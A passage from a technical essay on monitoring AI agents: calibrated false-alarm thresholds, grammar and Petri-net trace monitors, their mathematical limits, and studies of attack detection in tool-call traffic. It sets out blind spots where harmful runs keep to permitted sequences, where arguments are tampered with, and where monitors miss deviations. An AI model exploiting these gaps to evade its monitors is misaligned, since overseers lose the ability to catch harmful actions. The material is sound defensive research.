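| MATH | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reward model | 0.692 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several searches | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.654 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reward model | 0.624 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.602 |
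| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reward model | 0.592 |

OctoTools and Aviary call tools, whereas Sonnet 4 only reasoned step by step. The reward model is a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. Each experiment used 50 random splits, with 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing.

Four other methods served as comparisons. The raw verifier flags a run if the estimated probability of success ever falls below α. The second method does the same after recalibrating these probabilities to match how often runs succeed. The third applies the strict rank rule to the verifier's scores without calculating a ratio. The fourth, "randomized Ville", uses the estimated ratio with a limit of 1/α, which it lowers by a random factor at the last step to catch more failures.

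E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit on all six datasets, and no other method that did so caught more failures. On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, the results were:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Rank rule on the verifier's scores | 12% | 36% |

Randomized Ville exceeded its limit on all but two of the six datasets, MedQA and GSM8k, probably because of error in the estimated ratio.

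Recalibrating the verifier didn't reliably control false alarms either, and Sadhuka and colleagues give an example of why. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.005 probability of success and the other 1% a probability of 0.5, and both probabilities are correct. About half of the successful runs then have a score of 0.005, so flagging every run that scores below 0.01 would flag that half, not 1% of the successful runs.

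E-valuator also tended to stop failing runs sooner. On MATH with a limit of 30%, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. But the savings were modest. Stopping the flagged MATH runs used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, while skipping a random 16% of the problems would have used about 84% of the tokens and kept about 84% of the correct answers. Many of the MATH alarms came right after the first step, so the monitor may have been detecting hard problems rather than bad runs.

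E-valuator worked with as few as 100 labelled runs on MATH, although the results varied more. Replacing logistic regression with another classifier made little difference. The clearest results are at false-alarm limits of 30% or 40%, far higher than most operators would accept. At 1%, E-valuator would need many more successful runs and would probably catch far fewer failures.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score to test whether the likelihood ratio justifies its added complexity. For 199 acceptable runs and a 5% target, the single threshold is the 190th-score rule. The tests used MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, plus two sets of harmful conversations. A version of E-valuator with a fixed limit of 1/α exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral at 5% and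 10%, so the strict rank rule is necessary.

Neither E-valuator nor the single threshold consistently caught more bad outputs. E-valuator did better on one set of harmful conversations, and the single threshold did better on the other. On MATH, E-valuator caught more wrong answers overall, but the single threshold caught them earlier, about halfway through.

This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that E-valuator was usually faster than thresholds on the raw scores, but the two studies used different verifiers and measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the bad outputs that a method catches, so a method that also catches difficult cases near the end looks slower.

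Verifier quality mattered more than the choice between these methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong answers caught at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to about 50%. For a ticket monitor, better symbols or rules may therefore help more than a more sophisticated threshold.

### When bad runs are rare

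When bad runs are rare, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) can be very low even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a company has 30,000 agent runs a day, of which 3 are bad. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and has a 1% false-alarm rate will raise an average of about 300 false alarms and 2.4 correct ones a day, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. Even if the monitor caught every bad run, only 3 of about 303 alarms would be correct.

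Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. His example was a small office whose computers log a million records a day, with two intrusions a day that each affect ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even a detector that recognises every intrusion record needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, whereas keeping perfect detection but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

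Axelsson also worried about the person who receives the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. An attacker can exploit this by acting when the staff are used to false alarms. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection itself, so the 50% figure is only a rough guide.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,500 for half of the company's alarms to be real, assuming the monitor still caught 80% of bad runs. Calibrating to that rate would take at least 12,499 acceptable runs. With a likelihood ratio, the limit would rise from 100 to 12,500, and the ticket agent would have to open six nested tickets instead of three to cross it.

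A second check can reduce false alarms without such a strict threshold. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor reviews the 300 or so alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. A person would then receive about eight alarms a day, two of them real. This assumes the two monitors make different mistakes. If unusual but harmless customer requests set off both, the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

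### Early alarms and the cost of errors

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Suppose the company's three bad runs are runaway ticket agents. The table counts only alarms caused by nested opens at the very start of a run:

| Limit on the ratio | Alarm at nested open | False alarms per day | Runaway runs caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | second | 588 | 1.5 |
| 100 | third | 82 | 1.0 |
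| 12,500 | sixth | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The best limit depends on what each error costs. Polson and colleagues give a formula for it:

limit = (acceptable runs / bad runs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed bad run).

The company has about 10,000 acceptable runs for each bad one. If missing a runaway is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 100, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is 10. A limit of 12,500 would make sense only if a miss were less bad than a false alarm.

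The formula therefore leads to many more false alarms than Axelsson thought people would tolerate. It gives every false alarm the same weight, but the 500th of the day may do more harm than the first, because by then nobody is reading them carefully. An operator can address this with two limits. At 10, the monitor could start the automated second check, which uses few resources. At 100, it could pause the agent and call a person.

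The formula also leaves out the harm the agent could do while the monitor waits for more evidence. Opening another ticket does little harm, so the monitor can wait for a third or fourth before intervening. If the next action would delete customer records, the monitor should intervene on weaker evidence.

The threshold can also change during the run. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use an e-process to check whether a safety guarantee for a control system still holds in operation. One setting makes their threshold stricter at the start and gradually relaxes it to 1/α, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee but delays early alarms. The opposite setting allows earlier alarms but raises the false-alarm bound by an amount they calculate. This setting suits an agent that can do serious damage in its first few actions.

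An operator who cares most about missed violations can instead set the threshold using recorded bad runs. Schirmer and colleagues choose it so that, on average, the monitor misses no more than a given share of bad runs. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded bad runs. This method does not limit false alarms, which rose sharply in their tests when they allowed few misses. The guarantee also covers only bad runs like the recorded ones, so it probably won't cover a new kind of attack.

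## When the source is not context-free

In the ticket examples, a context-free grammar describes the permitted traces exactly, and a PCFG gives the acceptable runs the right probabilities. A real procedure or agent may satisfy neither condition. If no context-free grammar describes the permitted traces, a monitor built on one will forbid some correct runs or allow some incorrect ones. If a context-free grammar does describe them, but the agent's choices depend on its history in a way that no PCFG can reproduce, the monitor will still give correct verdicts but assign the wrong probabilities. This second problem concerns the *source*, the process that produces the traces.

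### Two procedures that no context-free grammar describes

Suppose there are billing tickets, which the agent opens with *o₁* and closes with *c₁*, and shipping tickets, with *o₂* and *c₂*. A company might permit either of these procedures:

- **Interleaved.** The agent works on both kinds side by side. Each close needs an earlier open of the same kind, and every ticket must be closed by the end, but the two kinds don't affect each other.
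- **Queue.** The agent closes tickets in the order in which it opened them.

An agent might open some billing tickets, then some shipping tickets, then close billing tickets, then close shipping tickets. Both procedures permit this run only if the agent closes as many tickets of each type as it opened. The permitted runs therefore have the form o₁ᵐ o₂ⁿ c₁ᵐ c₂ⁿ, where o and c mean opening and closing a ticket, subscripts 1 and 2 mean billing and shipping, and exponents count repetitions. Pynadath and Wellman's *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* gives a language of this form as an example that no context-free grammar can represent.

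To prove this, suppose that a context-free grammar described one of the procedures. A finite automaton can check that a run has its four groups of actions in the right order, and another context-free grammar always describes the runs that the first grammar produces and the automaton accepts. This second grammar would produce exactly the runs o₁ᵐ o₂ⁿ c₁ᵐ c₂ⁿ.

That grammar has a fixed number of nonterminals, so in a long enough run some nonterminal must occur inside itself. We can leave out the steps between the two occurrences and still have a run that the grammar produces. By the *pumping lemma*, we can choose these steps so that they produce at least one action and all their actions lie within a stretch of p actions, where p depends only on the grammar.

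Now let m and n both equal p. Then p shipping opens separate the billing opens from the billing closes, so no stretch of p actions includes both a billing open and a billing close. The same is true of shipping tickets. Leaving out the steps therefore removes opens without their closes, or closes without their opens. The grammar would produce a forbidden run, so no such grammar exists.

Both procedures are still easy to check. Two counters are enough for the interleaved one. For the queue, a short program can keep a list of open tickets and compare each close with the oldest. First-order rules over ticket numbers can express the same requirement. Probabilities are harder to calculate because the parsing methods for them need a context-free grammar.

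Suppose we use a context-free grammar anyway. There are four kinds of ticket, the company requires the queue order, and the agent has just opened one ticket of each kind, *o₁ o₂ o₃ o₄*. One candidate grammar closes the last-opened ticket first. A looser one tracks only how many tickets are open and picks the label of each close at random from the four, which adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits of surprisal per close. The table leaves out the surprisal of closing a ticket rather than doing something else.

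| Closes | Permitted by the queue | Last-opened-first-closed grammar | Counting grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ c₂ c₃ c₄ | yes | probability 0 from the first close | 8 bits |
| c₄ c₃ c₂ c₁ | no | 0 bits | 8 bits |
| c₂ c₁ c₄ c₃ | no | probability 0 from the first close | 8 bits |

The stricter grammar rejects the only correct run, and one of the wrong runs is completely predictable under it. The counting grammar accepts the correct run but gives all three runs the same score, so it would never detect an agent that closed tickets at random. An exact model of the queue would assign 0 bits of surprisal to each correct close and infinite surprisal to the first wrong one.

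### Simple traces with probabilities that no PCFG can produce

Now suppose that the agent opens one ticket, reads any number of records and closes it. A small finite automaton can check this. But suppose also that the number of reads, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4, so that the probability of exactly n reads is e⁻⁴ 4ⁿ / n!. The agent then becomes less and less likely to continue as it reads more. The simplest grammar, with one rule for another read and one for stopping, has to use the same probability every time:

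| Reads so far | True probability of another read | Grammar's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

A larger grammar can come closer, but no PCFG of any size can reproduce the distribution exactly. The proof uses a *generating function*, which combines the probabilities of all run lengths into one formula:

F(z) = Σ P(length = n) zⁿ.

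For a PCFG, we can find F by replacing every action in the rules with z. In the grammar for nested tickets, the function b for a ticket's contents satisfies

b = 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.5z² + 0.3z + 0.2z²b) × b,

and F(z) = z²b. Every PCFG gives a finite set of polynomial equations like this, one for each nonterminal. Eliminating the other unknowns leaves a single polynomial equation that connects F(z) and z. A function that satisfies such an equation is *algebraic*.

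The Poisson runs have N reads, an open and a close, so their generating function is z² e^(4(z−1)). If it were algebraic, e^(4z) would be too, and there would be polynomials p₀, …, p_k, with p_k not zero, such that

p_k(z) e^(4kz) + … + p₁(z) e^(4z) + p₀(z) = 0.

If we divide this by e^(4kz) and let z grow, every term except p_k(z) shrinks to zero, so p_k(z) must too. Only the zero polynomial does that, so p_k is zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption.

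More intuitively, a grammar that allows runs of any length must contain a loop. Each pass through the loop multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, so the probabilities of longer runs can't fall faster than geometrically. Poisson probabilities fall faster than any geometric sequence. The simple grammar gives 20 or more reads a probability of about 1 in 87, but the true probability is about 1 in 100 million. A monitor that used this grammar would not flag an agent as unusual when it was reading far too much.

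Run lengths can also vary too widely for a PCFG. Chi proves in *Statistical Properties of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* that a standard way of estimating rule probabilities from parsed examples always produces a grammar whose parse sizes have finite moments of every order, including variance. Suppose an agent makes n or more reads with probability n^(−1.5). The average is then 2.6 reads, but the variance is infinite, and about one run in 32,000 has at least 1,000 reads. A grammar with one looping rule and the same average gives such runs a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁹. This underestimate causes false alarms on long but ordinary runs.

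### How much a wrong grammar adds to the score

Let P(x) be the true probability of a complete run x, and G(x) the probability that the grammar gives it. The expected total surprisal of a run is

Σ P(x) log₂ (1 / G(x)) = Σ P(x) log₂ (1 / P(x)) + Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / G(x)).

The first sum on the right is the *entropy* of the source, the surprisal that would remain even with a perfect model. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from P to G, the surprisal added by using the wrong model. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

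For the Poisson agent, the entropy is 3.01 bits and the divergence is 0.60 bits, so the expected score is 3.61 bits. For the queue procedure, the counting grammar adds 2 bits per ticket. With the last-opened-first-closed grammar, the divergence is infinite if the source can produce even one correct run that the grammar forbids.

*Cross-Entropy and Estimation of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (Corazza and Satta, 2006) shows how to choose the probabilities of a PCFG with fixed rules to minimise the divergence when the source is richer than any PCFG. The best probability for each rule is the expected number of times a run uses it, divided by the expected number of times the run uses the nonterminal on its left. A Poisson run uses the looping rule four times on average and the stopping rule once, so the looping rule gets probability 4/5, the 0.80 in the table above. If recorded runs replace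 the known distribution, the formula becomes ordinary counting.

They also prove that the fitted grammar's average surprisal per run is the same on runs from the source as on runs it generates itself. Here both are 3.61 bits. This equality holds however bad the fit is, so an operator cannot detect a bad fit by comparing the average surprisal of acceptable runs with the grammar's prediction. Comparing the distributions of run lengths would reveal the problem, since 0.8% of the agent's runs have ten or more reads and the grammar predicts 10.7%.

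The equality makes the expected score easier to calculate. The usual method averages over a very large sample of runs. Corazza and Satta instead calculate the grammar's own entropy exactly from a set of linear equations, in time that grows with the cube of the number of nonterminals. In *Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Estimated from Infinite Distributions* (2007), they extend the theory to sources that supply only strings, without parse trees.

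This method finds the best probabilities for a given set of rules. It cannot add a missing rule, and it works only if every run of the source has a parse. It could therefore tune the counting grammar but not repair the last-opened-first-closed one. Measuring how much of the score comes from the wrong model also requires the entropy of the source, which nobody knows for a real agent.

### Bounded runs and the number of states

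Both impossibility results above depend on runs of unlimited length, but every real run ends, and an operator can cap its length. With a cap, only finitely many traces are permitted, so a finite automaton with a state for each prefix can recognise all of them. If each transition has a probability, the automaton can also reproduce any distribution over those traces.

The automaton may need many states, however. For a queue with four kinds of ticket, its state must record the kind of each open ticket, in order. That takes 85 states if at most three tickets are open at once, 1,365 for five and about 1.4 million for ten. The interleaved procedure needs only a count for each kind. With up to ten open tickets of each kind, it needs 11² = 121 states for two kinds and 11⁵ = 161,051 for five.

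A handwritten program can calculate the current state from a list or a few counters, so it doesn't have to store these states, but a model learned from logs has to estimate each state's probabilities from runs that reached it. For the Poisson agent, a separate state for each number of reads would remove the error up to the cap, but only about one run in 50,000 reaches 15 reads.

### Splitting the trace by ticket

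If every logged action includes a ticket number, the monitor can sort the actions by ticket and check each ticket separately. The sequence *o₁ o₂ r₁ r₂ w₁ c₁ c₂* is hard to follow because it mixes two procedures, but it separates into *o r w c* and *o r c*, which are both routine. The original ticket grammar can score each of them. Sorting by ticket also helps with an older problem in *plan recognition*, the task of inferring what somebody is trying to do from their actions so far. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) reports that plan recognisers for dialogue could not handle a user who switched back and forth between several plans.

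Splitting works well for the interleaved procedure, in which tickets are independent. For the queue procedure, it discards the only rule that matters, the order in which tickets must be closed, because that rule relates one ticket to another. The monitor would need a separate check to enforce it.

After splitting, the separate grammars do not model which ticket the agent works on next. If the agent chooses at random among four open tickets, that choice has 2 bits of surprisal that no ticket's score includes, and an agent that ignored one ticket for hours could have normal scores on all of them. False alarms also accumulate over tickets, as they do over actions, so the operator should calibrate the alarm threshold on the highest ticket score in each run.

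The greatest practical weakness is the ticket number. Many actions, such as a search or a shell command, don't have one. If the agent supplies the number, it can supply the wrong one, and the monitor then adds the action to the wrong trace.

### Grammars with a richer memory

Geib and Steedman (2007) argue in *On Natural Language Processing and Plan Recognition* that plan recognition needs *mildly context-sensitive* grammars. These include every context-free grammar and can also describe some crossing dependencies. Two examples are *tree-adjoining grammars*, which build structures by inserting trees into other trees, and *combinatory categorial grammars*, in which each word or action carries a description of what it can combine with.

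Their example is a bank robber who opens a bag, puts on a mask, takes out a gun and enters the bank. Opening the bag lets him put on the mask and take out the gun, and he needs both at the bank. Whichever he does first, the links between the actions cross. But the plan permits only these two orders, so a finite automaton can recognise both. The example supports using richer grammars to explain how the actions depend on each other. A monitor that only has to recognise permitted sequences needs such a grammar only if the number of crossing links has no limit, as in the queue procedure.

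Even then, tree-adjoining grammars are not always enough. They can describe o₁ᵐ o₂ⁿ c₁ᵐ c₂ⁿ, and they can keep four counts equal but not five. Suppose the agent opens m tickets of the first kind, then closes them one at a time, opening a ticket of the second kind after each. It does the same with the second and third kinds, then with the third and fourth, and finally closes the remaining tickets. The run is o₁ᵐ (c₁o₂)ᵐ (c₂o₃)ᵐ (c₃o₄)ᵐ c₄ᵐ, and the queue order forces all five exponents to be equal. Tree-adjoining grammars therefore can't describe a queue in which new tickets keep arriving. Geib and Steedman leave open whether plan recognition needs an even stronger formalism.

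The extra power also requires more computation. The standard worst-case parsing time grows with the cube of the run's length for a context-free grammar and with the sixth power for a tree-adjoining grammar, so doubling the length multiplies that time by 64 instead of eight. A monitor would also need prefix probabilities. Pasti and colleagues say the idea behind their prefix grammar extends naturally to other kinds of grammar, but they report timings only for context-free ones.

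Geib and Steedman write that real applications will need a further extension to handle several interleaved goals. They also explain that writing every order into a context-free grammar is impractical, because six steps that may come in any order would require 720 rules. Linguists therefore developed grammars that state the parts of a task separately from their order.

Geib, in *Delaying Commitment in Plan Recognition Using Combinatory Categorial Grammars*, turned the proposal into a system called ELEXIR, which saves time by not committing to a goal too early. People first had to write its grammars by hand, but Geib and Kantharaju (2018), in *Learning Combinatory Categorial Grammars for Plan Recognition*, learn them from successful runs labelled with their goals. Learning from an agent's logs would require such labels too, though the user's request may supply them.

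### Rule probabilities that depend on a state

A grammar with more memory doesn't by itself solve the Poisson problem, because its rule probabilities may still be fixed. Pynadath and Wellman's *probabilistic state-dependent grammars* let each rule's probability vary with a state added to the PCFG, such as a car's position and speed. After every action, the state changes according to its own probabilities.

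For the Poisson agent, the state would be the number of reads so far. The rule for another read could then have probability 0.98 at the start and 0.35 after ten reads, exactly as in the source. If the state can hold unlimited counts, such a grammar can also produce sequences of the form o₁ᵐ o₂ⁿ c₁ᵐ c₂ⁿ.

If there are finitely many states, an ordinary PCFG can do the same, but each nonterminal must record the states in which it begins and ends. This can multiply the grammar's size by up to |Q|^(m+1), where |Q| is the number of states and m is the length of the longest rule. With 20 states and a longest rule of three symbols, the factor could be as high as 160,000.

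Pynadath and Wellman avoid the larger grammar with an algorithm that tracks each level of the plan separately. Their model of highway driving has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible states, but only 18 remain possible given the observations. An update took one second on a workstation of the time. Update time grows with the square of the number of states that remain possible, so the method is fast if the log records the whole state and may be unusable if much of it is hidden.

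Their efficient algorithm also allows recursion only at the end of a rule, as in driving, where one manoeuvre follows another. The ticket grammar recurses in the middle of a rule, between an open and its close, so we would have to cap the nesting depth to use the algorithm. The algorithm also assumes that actions within each plan come one at a time in a fixed order, which excludes most forms of parallel work.

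Later work on ELEXIR made a similar change. According to a progress report from the Xperience project, the state of the world can strongly affect which plans and goals an agent adopts, so the developers added a model of that state and made ELEXIR's probabilities depend on it.

### Petri nets and trace expressions

*Petri nets* are a standard model for parallel work. A net has places that hold tokens, and each action removes tokens from some places and adds them to others. In the interleaved procedure, opening a billing ticket adds a token to one place and closing it removes the token, while shipping tickets use another place. The net can hold any number of tokens, so it checks both counts without listing the ways to interleave billing and shipping actions.

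If a prefix doesn't fit the net, a *prefix alignment* makes it fit with the fewest edits, each of which skips a logged action or inserts a missing one. For *o₁ c₁ c₁*, the only edit needed is to skip the second close. The monitor can then continue from the repaired prefix, whereas a PCFG gives probability zero to everything after the error.

The search for the smallest repair can be slow. Ten parallel procedures with five steps each have 6¹⁰ combined states, or about 60 million. An ordinary Petri net also has no probabilities. Its tokens are interchangeable, so it can't enforce the queue order unless the tokens carry ticket numbers.

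*Trace expressions* describe permitted traces with operators for sequence, choice, intersection and *shuffle*, which allows two traces to interleave freely. The interleaved procedure is the shuffle of a billing expression and a shipping expression. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, add probabilities mainly to handle gaps in the log. When the log has a gap where an unknown action occurred, the monitor keeps every possible explanation with its probability.

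In one of their examples, a first gap has two possible explanations, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A second gap raises the number of explanations to four, with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. If the monitor instead observes an event that fits only the first of the two original explanations, it discards the other but leaves the first at 0.7. The probability doesn't rise to 1 because the discarded explanation may be true, in which case the new event is a violation.

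The number of explanations can grow quickly. If each of 20 gaps has two possibilities, there could be more than a million explanations. Ancona and colleagues propose dividing the work among several monitors. They leave it to later work to analyze how much computation is needed and to run tests in real settings.

The probabilities in trace expressions depend only on which events are possible next. The Poisson agent can always read again or close the ticket, so another read would get the same probability after one read as after 20. Trace expressions can therefore describe the interleaved procedure and still give the wrong probabilities for the Poisson agent. A designer could fix this by giving the first, second and third reads different symbols, but that brings back the large number of states.

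### Neural sequence models

A neural network can estimate the probability of the next action from the whole prefix. With enough recorded runs, it could learn that the Poisson agent's probability of another read falls from 0.98 to 0.35, without anyone defining a state. It may still be wrong on runs longer than those in its training data.

A standard network also gives every action a positive probability, even a forbidden one. To fix this, the monitor can first run a short program that determines exactly which actions the queue permits, then rescale the network's probabilities for those actions so that they add up to 1. This looks like the most practical choice for most agents, since the rules and the probabilities no longer have to come from the same model. The network still has to be trained on many acceptable runs and retrained when the agent changes.

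### Which guarantees survive a wrong model

Errors in the model's probabilities can't affect an exact check of the rules, which doesn't use them. Conformal calibration also keeps its false-alarm guarantee, however poor the model behind the scores, as long as new acceptable runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. However, a poor model may miss more violations. With the counting grammar, the monitor can keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of the runs whose only fault was the order of closing.

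A likelihood ratio with a fixed limit of 1/α is different, because its guarantee assumes that the model of acceptable runs is right. Let Q(x) be the probability of a run under the suspected bad behaviour. On acceptable runs, the logarithm of the ratio Q(x) / G(x) grows on average by

divergence from P to G − divergence from P to Q.

If the model of bad behaviour fits the acceptable runs better than the grammar does, the evidence against an agent that behaves acceptably grows without limit.

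Suppose Q describes an agent that reads slightly too much, with a Poisson mean of 5 instead of 4. Its divergence from the acceptable runs is only 0.15 bits, compared with 0.60 for the fitted grammar. If the monitor carries its evidence over from one ticket to the next, the ratio grows by about 0.44 bits per ticket and reaches the limit of 100, or 6.64 bits, after about 15 tickets on average. The false alarm rate was supposed to be at most 1%, but given enough tickets the monitor will flag every acceptable agent.

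### A monitor that allows for a range of models

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a *robust model*, which specifies a set of acceptable next-step distributions for each history, instead of requiring one exact model. The source may use a different distribution after every history, and it doesn't have to be a Markov chain or have a grammar that describes it.

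The monitor starts with a score of 1. At each step, it bets against the model by assigning a multiplier to every possible next event, with an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in that step's set. It then multiplies its score by the multiplier for the event that occurs, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 1/α. The score is an e-process for every source that stays within the sets, so the false-alarm limit of α holds for all of them.

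Suppose we know only that the probability of an acceptable ticket agent opening another ticket directly after an open is between 0.10 and 0.20, and that for a runaway agent it is 0.7. The acceptable distribution closest to the runaway one has probability 0.20, so the monitor multiplies its score by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for another open and by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for anything else. The expected value of this multiplier is 1 if the true probability is 0.20 and about 0.69 if it is 0.10. Four nested opens bring the score to 150, which is above the limit of 100 and raises the alarm. With an exact probability of 0.14, three were enough, so allowing for the range delays the alarm by one action in this case.

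Kurečka and colleagues consider sets made up of the averages of finitely many distributions. They prove that for any monitor with a valid false-alarm limit on such a set, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early on every run that the model allows. Good bets are hard to find, because the monitor usually doesn't know how the source differs from the model. Their version runs 300 betting rules in parallel and averages the scores, which preserves the false-alarm limit. The rules can use any features of the history that the designer provides.

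The new monitor was tested on 925 combinations of environment, model error and type of model, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps each and a 5% limit on false alarms. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, the tests included only runs in which an ideal monitor, which was given the true probabilities, detected the error. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 21.5% for one that estimates every transition separately and 15.8% for one that uses only how well the model predicted each event.

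The last of these can miss prediction errors that average out, and so can a surprisal monitor. In one example, an agent moves left and right along a line, and the model gives each move a 75% chance of success. A wind raises the true chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed overall, as predicted. A score based only on the predicted probabilities therefore can't reveal the wind, although a monitor that also receives the agent's position can detect it.

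Useful features also shorten the time to an alarm. In a version where the agent usually tries to move left, the monitor that estimates each transition separately needed about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm, while the new monitor with positions as features needed about 350. Even 350 steps is long for an agent whose ticket runs average 9.4 actions, so detecting small deviations would require combining evidence from many runs. None of the tests involved a language-model agent.

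The guarantee also requires each set to contain the true probability after that particular history, which an average from the logs doesn't establish. For the Poisson agent, a single range that covers every history of up to 20 reads must extend from 0.19 to 0.98. A monitor using that range would need more than 500 reads to reach a limit of 100 and detect an agent that keeps reading with probability 0.99. A monitor using the exact probability for each number of reads would need ten.

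## Harmful runs that keep to permitted sequences

Suppose customer 733 asks for a new delivery address. The ticket agent opens a ticket, reads record 733, writes the new address to it and closes the ticket. In another run, the agent does the same with record 734 by mistake, so customer 734's parcels now go to customer 733. Both runs have the sequence *o r w c*. A rule that each write must follow a read of the same customer number doesn't catch the mistake, because the agent read and changed the same wrong record.

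φ turns both runs into the same string, so no monitor that receives only these symbols can tell them apart. The automaton accepts both, the ticket grammar gives both a probability of 0.105, and a neural network of any size would give them equal scores. If harmful runs have the same mix of sequences as acceptable ones, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 5% of the harmful runs, the same as random alarms at that rate would.

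### Three blind spots

A permitted sequence of calls can still do harm through the contents of an argument or message. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always calls send_email(body), while written instructions tell the agent's model how to compose the body. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, and another tells the model to copy in a credential from its context. Both versions run the same code and make the same call, but they send different messages. The paper proves that if the evidence from a review before deployment leads to the same judgement on both versions, a reviewer who must never let a leak through has to keep the runtime check on both. The evidence that would distinguish them is the message, which exists only just before the call.

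A run may also cause harm through an effect that the log doesn't record. Suppose record 901 belongs to a business customer, and any change to it makes the database send a copy to an outside marketing firm. The log contains the same *w* as it would for a change to any other record. A monitor that treats the log as complete will incorrectly report that no data left the company.

Finally, a run can be harmful because of a purpose that the specification doesn't mention. An employee might open a ticket to find out a former partner's new address, and have the agent add a routine note to the record. The sequence is *o r w c*, the record matches the ticket and the log is complete, but the ticket procedure has no rule about why somebody opens a ticket. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar gap between permissions, noting that an agent allowed to read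 a document isn't necessarily allowed to send it to anyone.

### Attack detection in tool-call traffic

How much worse a monitor detects attacks when it ignores content depends on the attacks. Zavrak (2026) measured this in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, using agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface.

The main data are runs from RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks in areas such as file management and web search. The runs consist of 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Of the attacks, 7.2% change a call's arguments, 11.1% change a tool's response and 81.9% change both. For example, an attack may replace a file path or change the result of a safety check from "true" to "false".

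Zavrak represented each session as a graph, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that share data, and trained neural networks to recognise attacked sessions. One version received only metadata: the tool's name, the length of the response, and a hash of the arguments (a number computed from their text that doesn't reveal it). The other received the content of the arguments and responses, encoded as numbers that represent its meaning.

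On tasks absent from training, the metadata version had an AUROC of 0.640 and the content version 0.917. The content version caught 76.9% of attacks and flagged 10.7% of ordinary sessions. The order of the calls added little to detection. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 using the average and maximum of the content features across a session, which contain no information about order.

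The wrong-record run resembles the attacks that the network detected least often. In one test, it detected 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one identifier with another barely changes the meaning of the text, so it barely changes the numerical representation.

The comparison favours content because the RAS-Eval attacks are designed to alter arguments and responses. It is also an unfair test of a sequence check because the links between consecutive calls have no direction. A session that backs up data and then deletes it therefore looks much the same as one that deletes it before backing it up. A finite automaton would do better on attacks that change the order of calls. The metadata score is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three splits of the data.

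Every attacked session also comes from one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the ordinary sessions come from eight, so the content classifier may have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but content still might. Testing on GLM-4-Flash sessions alone would remove the doubt, but there were too few ordinary ones. The detector classifies a session only after it ends, so these figures don't measure how well it would work partway through a session.

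The best classifier reached only 0.784 on ATBench, a more varied collection of 502 ordinary and 497 attacked sessions. These sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and the attacks are subtler.

### Why test scores are often too high

Zavrak also varied how the RAS-Eval sessions were divided between training and testing. A random split puts sessions of the same task on both sides. A task-disjoint split holds out whole tasks. With one type of network, the AUROCs were:

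| Features | Task-disjoint split | Random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 0.101 |

The 4,402 sessions cover 80 tasks, or about 55 sessions per task, so under a random split nearly every test session has dozens of sessions from the same task in the training data. A classifier can then learn which tools and arguments go with each task instead of what an attack looks like. The hash probably makes this easier, since it lets the classifier recognise arguments from the training data. An engineer who looked only at the random split would think metadata was nearly sufficient for detecting attacks.

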